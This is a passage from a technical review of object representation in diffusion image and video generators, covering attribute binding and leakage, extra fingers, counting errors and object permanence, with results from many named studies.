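Venkatesh and colleagues tested both methods on SpelkeBench, a set of 500 pictures with outlines of things that can move on their own. Given one point per object, SpelkeNet reached an average IoU of 68%, compared with 62% for SAM 2 and 48% for the counterfactual world model. When the systems had to find every object without a point, SAM 2 scored higher, with 68% against SpelkeNet's 57%. But only 11% of SAM 2's segments matched a real object, compared with 35% of SpelkeNet's.

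The benchmark's definition of an object favours SpelkeNet. SAM 2 often outlines a logo on a bottle or a camera's lens, which is a reasonable answer to a click on that spot but counts as an error here. The definition is still useful for moving objects in pictures. When Venkatesh and colleagues replaced SAM's masks with SpelkeNet's, the edited objects matched the correct result better in all four editing programs they tested.

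SpelkeNet never trained on masks, so the objection about fine-tuning doesn't apply to it. Its training did contain a strong clue, because the flow in a video often shows the outline of whatever is moving. SpelkeNet learned to predict such outlines from a still picture. This shows that a model can learn to group parts into objects by predicting motion, but not that video generators such as Veo 3 do so, since SpelkeNet produces flow and works differently from a diffusion model.

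Movement also doesn't always separate one object from another. Poking the bottom of a stack selects everything that rests on it, and Spelke's definition has the same problem with a horse and its rider. Poking something at the top may separate it from what is below, but a single grouping can't show whether the model represents the stack as one object or several.

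## Why do two objects in a picture blend or exchange properties?

For the prompt "a cat and a rabbit", older image generators often draw a single animal with a cat's face and a rabbit's ears. In *INITNO*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2024) found this error with Stable Diffusion 1.4 and with several methods meant to correct it. But for "a cat and a dog", the same model succeeded or failed depending only on the random noise it started from, so it can sometimes draw both animals.

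The cat and the rabbit can mix in the vectors that the text encoder produces, in the cross-attention between patches and words, or in the self-attention between patches.

### What the text encoder passes on

If the text encoder's vectors don't record which adjective goes with which noun, the denoiser can't reliably match them. Wang, Fan and Pan showed this in *Circuit Mechanisms for Spatial Relation Generation in Diffusion Transformers* (2026) by training small models to draw two coloured shapes from prompts such as "red square above and to the left of blue circle". In one version, each word had a fixed random vector with no information about its place in the prompt, so "red square above blue circle" and "blue square above red circle" gave the model identical input. It drew the right shapes in 86% of pictures and the right colours in 90%, but matched colours to shapes in only 42%. When the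 vectors also encoded word order, it matched them in 86%.

CLIP's text encoder, which many generators use, encodes word order but has a related weakness. CLIP matches pictures with captions by comparing one vector for each. It recognises colours and shapes this way but often can't tell which belong together, as in Clark and Jaini's caption test. Yet a probe trained on either vector alone can recover which colours and shapes belong together. *How can embedding models bind concepts?* (Uselis, Koishigarina and Oh, 2026) investigates how both can be true.

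They found that CLIP's vector for a scene with two objects is roughly the sum of one vector for each object:

f(scene) ≈ u(red cube) + u(blue sphere)

Such sums accounted for at least 90% of the variation in CLIP's text vectors, compared with 47% to 69% for an untrained text encoder. They accounted for 75% to 84% of the variation in image vectors for one set of rendered scenes. When Uselis and colleagues subtracted one object's vector from a scene's vector and added another's, probes identified the new objects almost every time.

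A sum like this preserves the pairing only if u(red cube) contains something beyond u(red) + u(cube). Otherwise, a red cube with a blue sphere and a blue cube with a red sphere both give

u(red) + u(cube) + u(blue) + u(sphere)

In CLIP, colour and shape account for most of the variation among object vectors, but each vector also has a part specific to its object's combination of the two. When Uselis and colleagues subtracted the colour and shape parts, probes could hardly identify colours or shapes separately, but still identified the whole objects 99% of the time from text vectors and 85% from image vectors.

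The combination-specific part doesn't seem to follow a simple rule. Uselis and colleagues trained small networks to predict CLIP's vector for a scene from a list of its colours and shapes, then tested them on unseen combinations. The predicted vectors usually contained the right colours and shapes, but a probe identified the right objects from the predicted image vectors at most 20% of the time. Uselis and colleagues conclude that CLIP has largely memorised its combinations, which makes it hard for the image and text encoders to agree on new ones.

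Encoders can overcome this weakness if they train on enough of the possible objects. The researchers also trained new pairs of encoders on artificial scenes of up to two objects and tested them only on unseen combinations. With 400 possible objects, the encoders needed to train on about half of them to bind reliably. With 2,500 or more, about 30% was enough. In the largest set, with 125,000 objects, accuracy jumped from below chance to nearly perfect as the share rose from 30% to 40%.

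The successful encoders' vectors fitted a formula that multiplies features, but not one that simply adds them. Multiplying the vectors for "red" and "cube" gives a result specific to that pair, and the same rule works for pairs absent from the encoder's training data. These results may help explain why the small diffusion models in MOSAIC did poorly on new combinations when trained on only 20 of 100 possible pairs.

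Cross-attention usually receives a separate vector for each word, so CLIP's summary vector can't fully explain a generator's errors. The vector for "cube" may still encode that the cube is red even if the summary vector has lost that connection. But the text encoder also produces vectors for end-of-sequence markers after the last word. *Addressing Text Embedding Leakage in Diffusion-Based Image Editing* traces attribute leakage to these vectors, which combine attributes from the whole prompt. When a patch of either object uses them, it can receive both objects' attributes.

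### Is the information missing or misaligned?

Newer generators such as Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX add T5, which preserves more of the prompt's structure, but binding errors persist. Hemmat, Vali Sanian and colleagues (2026) argue in *ORCA* that the binding information is therefore present but misaligned. T5's vectors reflect how language is organised, and the usual training objective doesn't directly reward the denoiser for matching that structure to a picture's structure.

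The method adds a term to the training objective. It uses the difference between each prompt's T5 and CLIP vectors to select part of the denoiser's activations. The added term trains that part to predict the main features that DINOv2 extracts from the clean picture. The term is used only during training, so generation works as before.

Hemmat and colleagues compared ORCA with ordinary training and with REPA, an earlier method that also aligns the denoiser with DINOv2 but doesn't use the prompt to do so. Their largest model scored 29.1% on GenEval after 200,000 training steps with ORCA. After 400,000 steps, it scored 24.7% with ordinary training and 27.5% with REPA. The table shows percentage scores by category after 150,000 steps.

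| Category | Ordinary training | REPA | ORCA |
|---|---|---|---|
| One object | 51.6 | 63.8 | 63.4 |
| Colour of one object | 43.1 | 62.0 | 63.8 |
| Two objects | 3.8 | 4.0 | 6.1 |
| Number of objects | 11.6 | 11.6 | 15.9 |
| Relative position | 2.5 | 5.0 | 7.3 |
| Colours of two objects | 2.3 | 3.0 | 6.8 |

About two-thirds of ORCA's gain over ordinary training comes from prompts with one object, which can't cause confusion between objects. Its advantage over REPA comes mostly from the other categories, as the misalignment theory predicts. But all three models nearly always failed to draw two requested objects, so the comparison provides little evidence about generators that can. Hemmat and colleagues trained each version only once. When they tested whether the difference between T5 and CLIP was essential, they measured overall image quality rather than binding. Misalignment remains a plausible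 explanation that nobody has tested on a large generator.

### How a denoiser extracts a spatial relation

Wang and colleagues looked inside their small models to see how "above" or "left" in the prompt determines where a shape appears. The answer depended on the text encoder. In the model with random word vectors and word order, two cross-attention heads do most of the work:

1. The relation head compares the relation words with each patch's position. For "above", the match gets stronger towards the top of the picture. The head then adds a tag to the patches where the first shape should go. It is active from the first denoising step, before there is any picture to respond to.
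2. The object head is active a few steps later. It connects the tagged patches with the word for the right shape, and that shape develops there.

Cutting the relation head's link to the relation words lowered relation accuracy from 67% to 33%, and cutting the object head's link to the shape words lowered shape accuracy from 90% to 76%. Doing the same to other heads had little effect. Wang and colleagues also fed the relation head's output directly into the object head, which then connected the tagged positions with the word "square". Without the tag, the object head showed no clear pattern. So a diffusion transformer can learn an explicit way to bind a shape to a place, and the same tag works for any shape.

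The model with T5 learned a different method. T5 mixes information between words before the denoiser receives them, so the vector for the second shape word already contains the relation. Hiding the relation words from the denoiser made little difference, but hiding the second shape word lowered accuracy on shapes, binding and relations by 50%. Wang and colleagues then changed only that word's vector, subtracting the part that encodes "lower left" and adding three times the part for "lower right". The shapes moved accordingly and kept their colours.

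Adding "the" before the second shape in the prompt affected the two methods differently. The table shows accuracy, in percent, before and after Wang and colleagues made this change. It includes a third model that used CLIP's text encoder.

| Text encoder | Relation, usual wording | Relation, with "the" | Colour and shape, with "the" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random vectors with word order | 84.3 | 86.2 | 87.7 |
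| T5 | 80.8 | 49.8 | 89.4 |
| CLIP | 75.9 | 78.2 | 80.5 |

With T5, the extra word shifts the second shape's vector in a direction that partly encodes "lower left" for the denoiser, so the layout shifts that way. The shapes keep their correct colours, which shows that a model can bind colours correctly while getting positions wrong.

Wang and colleagues attribute this fragility to several facts being fused in one word's vector. Fusion alone can't explain it, because the CLIP model also relies mainly on the shape words, and adding "the" didn't harm it. The word "the" also never appeared directly before a shape or its colour in the training captions, whereas large generators train on far more varied text. In PixArt-Sigma, a generator trained on real pictures, the information that a dog should be to the left of a human was mostly in the relation word and partly in the nouns.

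### Two words in one region

Cross-attention has to connect "cat" with one set of patches and "rabbit" with another. It does this using each patch's query, so patches with similar queries receive similar information from the prompt. In *Be Yourself*, Dahary, Patashnik and colleagues (2024) plotted these queries for Stable Diffusion. When they generated a kitten and a puppy in separate pictures, the two groups of queries overlapped slightly. The queries for a hamster and a squirrel, also in separate pictures, were thoroughly mixed.

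When each pair appeared in the same picture, both sets of queries mixed. The puppy had a kitten's raised ears and triangular nose, and the squirrel had the hamster's pink feet.

Objects from dissimilar categories can also exchange visual features. Stable Diffusion did this with a lizard and a piece of fruit. Their queries overlapped only in the layer with the highest resolution, which mainly affects surface appearance, and Dahary and colleagues point out that the two have surprisingly similar textures.

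Sundaram, Pal and colleagues (2024), in *CoCoNO*, compared the patches that each word attracts with the regions that self-attention treats as separate things. They found several kinds of mismatch in Stable Diffusion 2.1:

- "Wolf" and "bear" both connected strongly with patches, but all of those patches lay in a single region. The picture had only one animal.
- For "cat" and "dog", there were two regions, but "dog" connected with both. The model drew two dogs.
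- "Turtle" connected with part of the dolphin's region. The dolphin had a turtle-like texture on exactly those parts, including its fins.

A poor match between words and regions can lead to a missing animal, a duplicate or a blend. These are selected examples, so they don't show how often each mismatch occurs.

### Patches that draw on the wrong animal

Even if every word connects with the right region, features can pass between animals through self-attention. In a picture of a crab and a frog, Dahary and colleagues found that patches on the animals' eyes and legs attended strongly to the same body part on the other animal. Both animals came out with a crab-like colour and a frog's toe pads.

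A small example shows why similar objects are at greater risk. Attention turns the match between a query and each key into a score z, and gives source i the weight

w_i = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

Suppose that a patch on the cat's left ear can draw on only two sources. The cat's right ear scores 4 and the rabbit's ear scores 3. The weights are then

e⁴ / (e⁴ + e³) ≈ 0.73 and e³ / (e⁴ + e³) ≈ 0.27

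Over a quarter of the mix comes from the wrong animal, even though the cat's own ear matches better. If the second source were a teapot that scored 0, the cat's ear would get a weight of 0.98 and the teapot 0.02.

The attention weight never reaches zero, and a real patch has thousands of sources. If ten patches of the cat score 4 and a hundred patches of the teapot score 0, the teapot still supplies about 15% of the mix. This mixing happens in every self-attention layer at every denoising step. But the network adds the mix to what the patch already contains, so these percentages don't translate directly into visible errors.

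*Improving Multi-Subject Consistency in Open-Domain Image Generation with Isolation and Reposition Attention* (2024) reports measurements of this attraction. In a picture with two characters, the average response per patch was 0.117 from the other character and 0.104 from the background. With three characters, the figures were 0.136 and 0.100. The differences are modest, and attention between characters isn't always harmful. Dahary and colleagues note that drawing on similar patches helps the model remove noise and make a coherent scene.

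*Storybooth* (2025) gives more direct evidence that self-attention spreads features. To keep characters consistent across the pictures in a story, some methods let patches attend to patches in the other pictures. This improved consistency but also increased leakage between characters, and a black-and-white cat ended up with a dog's face. Letting each patch attend only to patches of the same character limited this leakage.

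### What happens when researchers block the exchange

Dahary and colleagues' repair, Bounded Attention, also restricts which patches and words can exchange information. The user draws a box for each object, and the method changes the attention weights to

softmax(QKᵀ + M)

Here Q and K contain the queries and keys. M is 0 for permitted links and −∞ for links between different objects, so the weights of those links become exactly zero. During the early steps, the method also adjusts the latent to keep each object in its box. Later, it replaces the boxes with outlines that it finds by grouping the self-attention maps.

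On prompts that specified how many objects to show, Bounded Attention raised Stable Diffusion's recall (the share of requested objects that appeared) from 0.78 to 0.88. Accuracy on positions rose from 0.19 to 0.36, but another method that uses boxes reached 0.35 without blocking these links, so that improvement probably comes from the boxes. The blocking matters more for keeping similar objects distinct. In one test, omitting it during denoising turned a puppy into a second kitten.

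The most informative case is the hamster and the squirrel, which came out distinct with Bounded Attention even though their queries were still mixed. Similar queries therefore don't make objects merge unless information can also pass between the objects. Another method implicitly pushes the queries of different objects apart, and in Dahary and colleagues' example this removed the puppy's face.

Guo and colleagues instead changed the starting noise and left the denoiser alone. They take the self-attention maps A and B at the patches where the words for two objects respond most strongly, and measure their overlap as

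Σ min(A, B) / Σ (A + B)

The overlap score is 0 if the maps don't overlap and 0.5 if they are identical. The method adjusts the starting noise until the score is low and each word has a strong response somewhere. Twelve volunteers compared the resulting pictures with those from six other systems. They chose Guo and colleagues' pictures 63% of the time, against 4% for unmodified Stable Diffusion. The method doesn't change the network's weights, so the network must already have been able to draw these scenes. Some starting noise evidently leads it to give two objects the same region.

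Low overlap in self-attention isn't enough to keep two objects from blending, however. Sundaram and colleagues found the turtle-textured dolphin in a picture that Guo and colleagues' method had already corrected, even though the two self-attention maps didn't overlap. They required each word to have its own region, and then also to stay out of the other object's region. The first requirement raised a score for how well pictures match their prompts from 0.60 to 0.71, and adding the second raised it to 0.76. In their example of a cat and a dog, the first requirement produced two animals, and only the second made one a cat and the other a dog.

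The same kind of error persists in FLUX. *DeLeaker* (Ventura, Toker and colleagues, 2025) collected 1,130 FLUX pictures in which people had confirmed leakage, where one object takes on features of another, such as a horse with a cow's ears and mouth. Most of the prompts paired similar animals. Leakage between fruits and vegetables was rare when a prompt included two kinds but appeared when it included three.

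DeLeaker doesn't need boxes. It uses FLUX's own attention between words and patches in the early steps to work out which patches belong to which animal. It then makes three changes:

- It blocks attention from each animal's patches to the other animal's word.
- It blocks only the strongest links between the two animals' patches, because weaker ones may help them interact naturally.
- It strengthens the link between each animal's patches and its own word.

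This method worked better than the competing ones, including some that received an external layout. The result suggests that FLUX often has a usable assignment of patches to animals early on but doesn't maintain it. The method still needs as input which words name the animals. Ventura and colleagues chose only pictures that had already failed, and a random change might also improve some of those, so the comparison with other repairs is better evidence than the improvement itself.

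Removing parts of the method showed that strengthening each animal's link to its own word mattered most. In FLUX, a weak link to the right word may therefore contribute as much to blending as a strong link to the wrong animal.

Researchers can also train a generator to keep objects apart. *MultiCrafter* (2025), which deals with pictures that combine several reference subjects, attributes the leakage of properties between subjects to entangled attention regions. It constrains attention during training, so users don't have to supply a layout. This suggests that diffusion transformers can learn to separate subjects more reliably when the training objective rewards separation.

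Blocking attention also has drawbacks. *MALeR* (2025) reports that layout-based methods can make unwanted extra subjects appear outside the boxes, and that adjusting the latent can make it less like the latents the denoiser was trained on.

Similarity doesn't explain every exchange either. A pirate doesn't look much like a parrot, but in the faulty clip, the pirate's patches attended more strongly to the speech than the parrot's did. Polaczek and colleagues argue that LTX-2 has learned to associate speech with human-like figures. Separating the two characters' patches wouldn't remove that association, or FLUX's association of stop signs with red.

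## Why do generators draw extra fingers and the wrong number of things?

Generators also make mistakes about objects when there is no prompt to misread. Aithal, Maini and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Hallucinations in Diffusion Models through Mode Interpolation*, trained a diffusion model on 5,000 photographs of hands against a plain white background, without captions. Some of the hands it generated had six to eight fingers, and others had too few. Captions therefore can't be the whole cause, and neither can photographs in which an object such as a cup hides some of the fingers, which is a common explanation for bad hands.

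### A smooth curve where the data have a gap

Aithal and colleagues attribute extra fingers and wrong counts to mode interpolation, which happens when a model produces something between two modes, or clusters of similar training examples.

The simplest case is a dataset of single numbers instead of pictures, half of them −1 and half +1. Suppose the training program adds noise with a variance of 0.04, and the denoiser has to estimate the original number from the noisy value x. The estimate with the lowest average squared error is the average of −1 and +1, weighted by how likely each is given x:

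D(x) = [e^(−(x−1)²/0.08) − e^(−(x+1)²/0.08)] / [e^(−(x−1)²/0.08) + e^(−(x+1)²/0.08)] = tanh(x/0.04)

The function tanh rises smoothly from −1 to +1. Here the curve's slope at zero is 1/0.04 = 25, so it is almost a step, and the ideal estimate is already 0.99 at x = 0.1. As the noise shrinks further, the curve gets steeper, and the ideal process ends at −1 or +1.

Neural networks tend to learn smoother curves. If a network learned tanh(5x), which has a slope of 5 at zero, its estimate for x = 0.1 would be only 0.46. If denoising ended there, the output would be 0.46, a number that never occurs in the data, but further steps would move it towards 1. Such outputs are rare in this example because only about one noisy value in 300,000 falls within 0.1 of zero.

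Aithal and colleagues found this pattern with three narrow clusters of numbers around 1, 2 and 3. Some of the 100 million samples they generated fell in the gaps between clusters. Fewer did when the model had more training data, the clusters were further apart or denoising took more steps. The learned curve was smoother than the ideal one, and no samples fell in the gaps when they used the ideal curve instead. This is strong evidence that smoothness causes the error in this simple setting.

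They then trained a model on small pictures divided into three columns. The first could contain a triangle, the second a square and the third a pentagon, each with a probability of one half. No training picture contained two shapes of the same kind, but about 5% of the generated pictures did.

Aithal and colleagues argue that the interpolation happens in the network's activations. Averaging the pixels of a picture with a square at the top and one with a square at the bottom would give two faint squares rather than two solid ones. In a two-dimensional map of the activations at the network's narrowest layer, pictures with two squares lay between those with a square at the top and those with one at the bottom. But such maps can distort distances, and the researchers didn't change the activations to test whether this position caused the second square.

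The evidence for hands is weaker still. Of about 130 generated hands that the researchers labelled, 40 had the wrong number of fingers. They interpret the extra fingers as mode interpolation because the fingers resemble the repeated squares, but they couldn't compare the network with an ideal denoiser for hands because nobody can calculate one. They call this explanation a hypothesis, and *Local Intrinsic Dimension Unveils Hallucinations in Diffusion Models* (2026) calls it an initial hypothesis.

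Aithal and colleagues also found a warning sign of these errors. At every denoising step, the network's output implies a prediction of the finished picture. In faulty samples, this prediction was still changing at a stage when it had settled in the others. Discarding the least stable samples removed 95% of the pictures with repeated shapes and kept 95% of the rest. For hands, it removed 80% of the bad samples and kept 81% of the good ones, which means discarding about 17 good hands along with 32 bad ones. They conclude that diffusion models "know" when they hallucinate. However, where the curve is steep, a small change in the noisy picture causes a large change in the prediction, so the instability could also arise in a network that doesn't represent the number of fingers.

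Interpolation can be useful. *Mitigating Diffusion Model Hallucinations with Dynamic Guidance* (2025) points out that people sometimes want a combination of attributes that lies between the training examples. The same smoothness that could help a model draw an unfamiliar shade of blue could also make it draw a sixth finger.

### Pictures that are right everywhere except as a whole

*An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models* (Kamb and Ganguli, 2024) starts from the fact that an ideal denoiser can only reproduce its training pictures, just as the ideal curve leads only to −1 or +1. Anything new that a diffusion model draws, including a third trouser leg, must therefore come from the network not matching the ideal denoiser exactly.

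They studied convolutional networks without attention, which have two built-in limits. The estimate for each pixel depends only on a window of nearby pixels, and the network applies the same rule at every location. Kamb and Ganguli worked out the best possible denoiser under these limits. It compares the noisy window N around a pixel with every square q of the same size in the training pictures, then averages the central pixels c_q of those squares:

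estimate = Σ_q w_q · c_q, where w_q is proportional to exp(−‖N − a_t · q‖² / 2s_t²)

As before, a_t and s_t are the proportions of picture and noise. This is the same kind of weighted average as in the −1 and +1 example, but calculated separately for each pixel.

Kamb and Ganguli call the finished picture a patch mosaic, where the patches are pieces of training pictures, not the units of a transformer. Each pixel matches the centre of the training patch that its surroundings resemble most, but distant parts can come from different training pictures. Their simplest example has two training pictures, one all black and one all white. An ideal denoiser can produce only those two, but the local denoiser, with windows of three by three pixels, can produce a huge number of blotchy pictures in which every pixel has the majority colour of its window.

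No step in this process counts parts across the whole image. Kamb and Ganguli measured the windows of trained networks and found that they were wide early in denoising but narrowed to less than about five pixels near the end. At that stage, the network sets a pixel on one side of a pair of trousers without any information about how many legs are forming elsewhere. Their networks drew trousers with three legs, tops with three arms and shoes with two toes.

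The theory predicts both general tendencies and individual pictures. Kamb and Ganguli took only the window sizes from the trained networks, gave the formula and the network the same starting noise, and compared the pictures they produced. The formula produced the same three-legged trousers as the network. The median r², which is 1 for a perfect prediction, was 0.94 to 0.96 for the best match on each of four sets of tiny pictures of digits, clothes, faces and everyday things.

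The match was weaker for a network with self-attention, where the median r² was 0.77, but still well above the 0.48 for a formula that can only reproduce training pictures. In the largest group of examples, the network seemed to turn the formula's mosaic into a coherent object on a smoother background. Attention isn't limited to a window, so one would expect a purely local theory to fail here. *Origins of Creativity in Attention-Based Diffusion Models* (Finn, Keller and colleagues, 2025) extends the theory to attention and predicts that attention makes pictures more consistent as a whole.

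### Can attention cure locality?

A network with attention can still learn to work locally. *Can We Achieve Efficient Diffusion without Self-Attention?* (2025) replaced all the self-attention in Stable Diffusion with a version limited to a window of 13 by 13 positions, and the pictures stayed coherent. Distant parts of a picture could still exchange information, because 13 positions can span most of the picture in the coarse layers of a U-Net, and each further layer extends the reach.

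Researchers also disagree about where locality comes from. *Locality in Image Diffusion Models Emerges from Data Statistics* (Lukoianov, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) attributes it to the training pictures rather than to convolution. Nearby pixels are usually strongly correlated, so a pixel's neighbours are the most useful guide to its value. The best linear denoiser shows similar locality even though nothing limits it to a window, and specialised sets of pictures produce very different patterns. A formula based on these correlations matched a trained network better than earlier formulas did.

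Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Text Hallucination of Diffusion Models via Local Generation Bias*, tested diffusion models on pictures that follow a rule no small region reveals. In one experiment, each picture contained 16 parentheses, with an even number facing each way. Any two of them are statistically independent, so the rule can only be detected from all 16 together. A U-Net with attention soon learned to draw clear parentheses, but about half of its pictures broke the rule, as expected by chance, and this had not improved by the end of training.

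In another experiment, each training picture contained four handwritten digits, and the two in the top row added up to the same number as the two in the bottom row. This rule held in 20.6% of the pictures generated by the U-Net and about 90% of those generated by a diffusion transformer. But the transformer succeeded by reproducing combinations from its training set. Fewer than 0.5% of its pictures contained a new combination that followed the rule.

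Lu and colleagues also measured how much the network's output in the region of one digit depended on that region alone, on a scale from 0 to 1. The U-Net's score stayed above 0.75 throughout training. The transformer's score also started high and fell only when the network began to memorise combinations. Giving a network access to the whole picture is therefore not enough to make it learn a rule that applies across the picture.

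Hands should be easier than these artificial rules, because the position of each finger is strongly related to the position of the next. But Lu and colleagues found similar behaviour with real English words and Chinese characters, whose parts aren't independent either. They also found strong local dependence in FLUX and Stable Diffusion 3.5, but tested for it only in images containing text.

### Measuring wrong counts

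Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Counting Hallucinations in Diffusion Models*, measured how often models without prompts draw the wrong number of things. They used three sets of training pictures:

- 30,000 pictures of a triangle, a square and a pentagon, with at most one of each and at least one shape in total.
- 30,000 realistic computer-rendered pictures of a mug, an apple and a clock on a wooden table, under the same rule.
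- 5,050 photographs of hands with exactly five fingers.

Separate networks counted the shapes, objects and fingertips in the generated pictures. Before the fingertips were counted, a classifier removed hands that were too blurred or deformed to count. When three people checked the results, the classifier was right more than 96% of the time and the finger counter more than 99%.

Fu and colleagues compared fast denoising methods, which take large steps, with the original method, which takes 1,000 small steps and adds fresh noise along the way. The table gives the percentage of all generated pictures with each fault.

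| Method | Shapes: wrong count | Objects: wrong count | Hands: wrong count | Hands: too deformed to count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast, 25 steps | 3.47 | 9.95 | 12.95 | 18.06 |
| Fast, 100 steps | 2.32 | 8.90 | 14.55 | 10.63 |
| Original, 1,000 steps | 0.64 | 4.99 | 10.75 | 2.39 |

With the fast method, more steps reduced the errors for shapes and objects but seemed to increase them for hands. Fu and colleagues suggest that extra steps may amplify local inconsistencies in complex pictures, but much of the increase comes from how they calculated the rate. With more steps, fewer hands were too deformed to count, so more hands could be recorded as having the wrong number of fingers. Among hands clear enough to count, the error rate barely changed, from 15.8% with 25 steps to 16.3% with 100.

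Extra steps therefore made the hands look better without correcting the number of fingers. If mode interpolation were the only cause, more steps should have reduced the errors, as they did with the shapes and objects. The original method lowered the error rate among clear hands to 11.0%, but it differs from the fast one in both the number of steps and the added noise, so we can't tell which of them helped.

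A standard statistical measure of image quality also failed to track counting errors. It correlated strongly with the share of deformed hands, but its correlation with wrong counts was positive for the tabletop objects and negative for the hands. A developer who improved a model by this measure alone could end up with one that draws good-looking hands with the wrong number of fingers.

Fu and colleagues reduced these errors with joint diffusion. They made a mask marking the shape of the hand in each training photograph, then trained the model to denoise the photograph and mask together. With the fast method and 100 steps, wrong finger counts fell only from 14.55% to 10.51%, while deformed hands fell from 10.63% to 2.29%. A mask is much simpler than a photograph, and learning the two together seems to help the model get the hand's structure right. Overall image quality got worse, perhaps because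 the model had to learn two things from only about 5,000 examples.

### How the starting noise sets the number

Prompts also make counting harder because the model has to turn a number word into that many objects. *Text-to-Image Diffusion Models Cannot Count, and Prompt Refinement Cannot Help* (Guo, Huo and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 generators from 2023 to 2025 on prompts for up to 15 objects, and counted a prompt as a success if any of four attempts was correct. Most models succeeded on 60% to 80% of prompts for one to five objects, but on under 10% of prompts for 11 to 15.

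Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested whether larger models or more data would fix counting errors in *Demystifying Numerosity in Diffusion Models*. They made training pictures by pasting 1 to 50 copies of simple line drawings at random places on a grey background. They fine-tuned two sizes of Stable Diffusion 3.5 and the larger FLUX.1-dev on 1,000 to 500,000 of these pictures, then asked for different numbers of rabbits, which were not in the training pictures. No version drew exactly the right number more than 23% of the time. For FLUX, the average error fell from 13.8 rabbits to 4.3 after fine-tuning on 1,000 pictures, but was 4.5 after fine-tuning on 500,000.

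One study traced wrong counts to the random noise from which each picture starts. It used a fine-tuned version of FLUX to generate 300,000 pictures, with 3,000 prompts for each of 100 starting noises. Pictures from the same noise had objects in nearly the same places, and the prompt mainly determined what appeared there. When the prompts asked for 30 to 50 objects, each starting noise tended to produce its own typical number, largely regardless of the number requested.

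Zhao and colleagues tested this by changing the noise. They placed a box for each requested object, reduced the noise inside each box to a tenth of its normal strength, and fine-tuned FLUX with this noise. For comparison, they tried prompts that described every object separately. The table gives the percentage of pictures with exactly the right number of objects.

| Method | 1–10 objects | 10–20 | 20–30 | Over 30 | Overall |
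|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary noise | 77.8 | 19.0 | 3.0 | 3.8 | 20.0 |
| Separate descriptions | 83.3 | 30.0 | 8.0 | 7.6 | 25.8 |
| Boxes in the noise | 87.8 | 94.9 | 96.2 | 75.0 | 85.3 |

A gentler version of the method also raised accuracy in realistic scenes with two to six objects, from 74.8% to 86.3%. This is good evidence that the noise controls the layout. It doesn't show that the model learned to count, because the program had already placed the right number of boxes and the model only had to draw one rabbit in each.

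Zhao and colleagues conclude that scaling fails because of a limitation in the design of diffusion models. In the MOSAIC experiments, however, Jeong and colleagues got small models to count well with enough training data. The two studies tested different things, which may explain the apparent conflict. The MOSAIC models learned from scratch to draw one to ten spheres and were tested on the same kind of sphere. Zhao and colleagues trained only a small set of added weights, went up to 50 objects and tested a kind of object missing from their training pictures. For counts from one to ten, their model reached 77.8% even with ordinary noise.

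The training was also short, at most 10,000 steps of 64 pictures each. That makes 640,000 pictures, enough to go through the largest set only about once but the smallest set hundreds of times. The results show that light fine-tuning doesn't teach a large generator to count to 50, but they leave open whether more training would.

The variety of the training data may matter as well as the amount. *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?* (2026) found that models handled new combinations of features better after training on more kinds of combination, and that this variety mattered more than the number of pictures. However, Zhao and colleagues found that training on their largest set, which had 250 kinds of object, didn't noticeably improve counting compared with their smallest, which had 20.

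### Can a model represent objects and still miscount them?

Of these explanations, only the strict version of the locality theory rules out object representations. A denoiser with a five-pixel window can't use a representation of a whole trouser leg, let alone both legs. The strict version describes small convolutional networks well, but only late in denoising, because their windows are much wider at the start. If locality is instead a tendency learned in training, a network could represent a whole hand but make too little use of that representation when drawing each finger.

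Mode interpolation could occur whether or not a network represents objects. A network could represent a square at the top and a square at the bottom as separate things, but switch too gradually between drawing one and drawing the other. A network that doesn't represent squares as objects could make the same error, so we can't tell from a repeated square which kind of network drew it.

The results on starting noise fit well with separate representations of instances, because the model can draw dozens of complete rabbits in marked places. But drawing a rabbit wherever the noise has a suitable mark might also be a purely local process, which would not need such representations. The model lacks a reliable way to get from the number in the prompt to the number of places, and the coarse number features that Mazur and colleagues found in FLUX could be part of the reason.

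A hand with six well-formed fingers has too many parts, but each finger is separate and has its own outline, unlike the parts of two animals blended together. To test whether the model represents each finger, researchers could look early in denoising for activations tied to one finger and suppress them. If the other five fingers stayed in place and the gap closed to leave a normal hand, the model would be using a representation of that finger, even though it drew too many.

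## Do video generators keep objects separate as they move, touch and disappear?

A generated video can look right in every frame and still gain or lose objects as it plays. *Training Object Permanence in World Models* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports two such errors from Google's Gemini Omni Flash 1.1. In one clip, three balls roll into a tunnel and four come out. In the other, a cue ball rolls towards a rack of six balls. Extra balls appear in the rack, bringing the total, including the cue ball, from seven to at least twelve, and the first ball that the cue ball hits then vanishes.

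Objects in generated videos also merge on contact, or stay whole when they should break or separate. *Physion-Eval* (Zhang, Jing and colleagues, 2026) shows this in clips of a dropped plate and of food under a knife. A cucumber under a hydraulic press divides into four equal sections. *VGI-Bench* (He, Wei and colleagues, 2026) shows a second car appearing from nowhere as a toy car drives through a maze.

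As with still pictures, the error alone doesn't show whether the model lost the information about a ball or kept it without using it.

### Six tests of hidden and solid objects

To test such cases systematically, Zhang, Yu and colleagues built a benchmark called WROP, partly based on experiments with infants. Its 150 programs each render many versions of one scene. A typical clip lasts five seconds. The model receives the first half and a written description, then generates the second half, in which the important event happens. Three groups of scenes test permanence (hidden objects continue to exist) and three test solidity (objects don't pass through each other). The table gives one example from each group.

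| Test | Scene | Failure |
|---|---|---|
| Passing behind something | Three balls roll into a tunnel in separate lanes | Four balls come out, in the wrong lanes |
| Behind a moving screen | A screen passes in front of three objects | The screen crosses an empty area, and the objects suddenly appear there |
| In a container | A turntable carries a cup with a ball under it from front to back | The cup now at the front lifts, and the ball is there |
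| Blocked by a barrier | A ball rolls towards a hole half its width | The ball goes through |
| Losing support | A plate slides out from under a ball | The ball hangs in the air, then slowly starts to fall |
| Collision | A cue ball hits six others | Extra balls appear and one vanishes |

The first and last failures come from Gemini Omni Flash and the other four from ByteDance's Seedance 2.5. In the clip with the cups, Seedance rotated the turntable correctly but left the ball in its old place, which resembles a failure to update an object file. But one clip can't show that the model generally ties objects to places.

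The barrier test is weaker evidence about whether models keep objects separate. In its most common failure, which also affected the two top-rated models, a ball passed through a hole that was too small. A model could make this error even if it represented the ball and the barrier as two objects.

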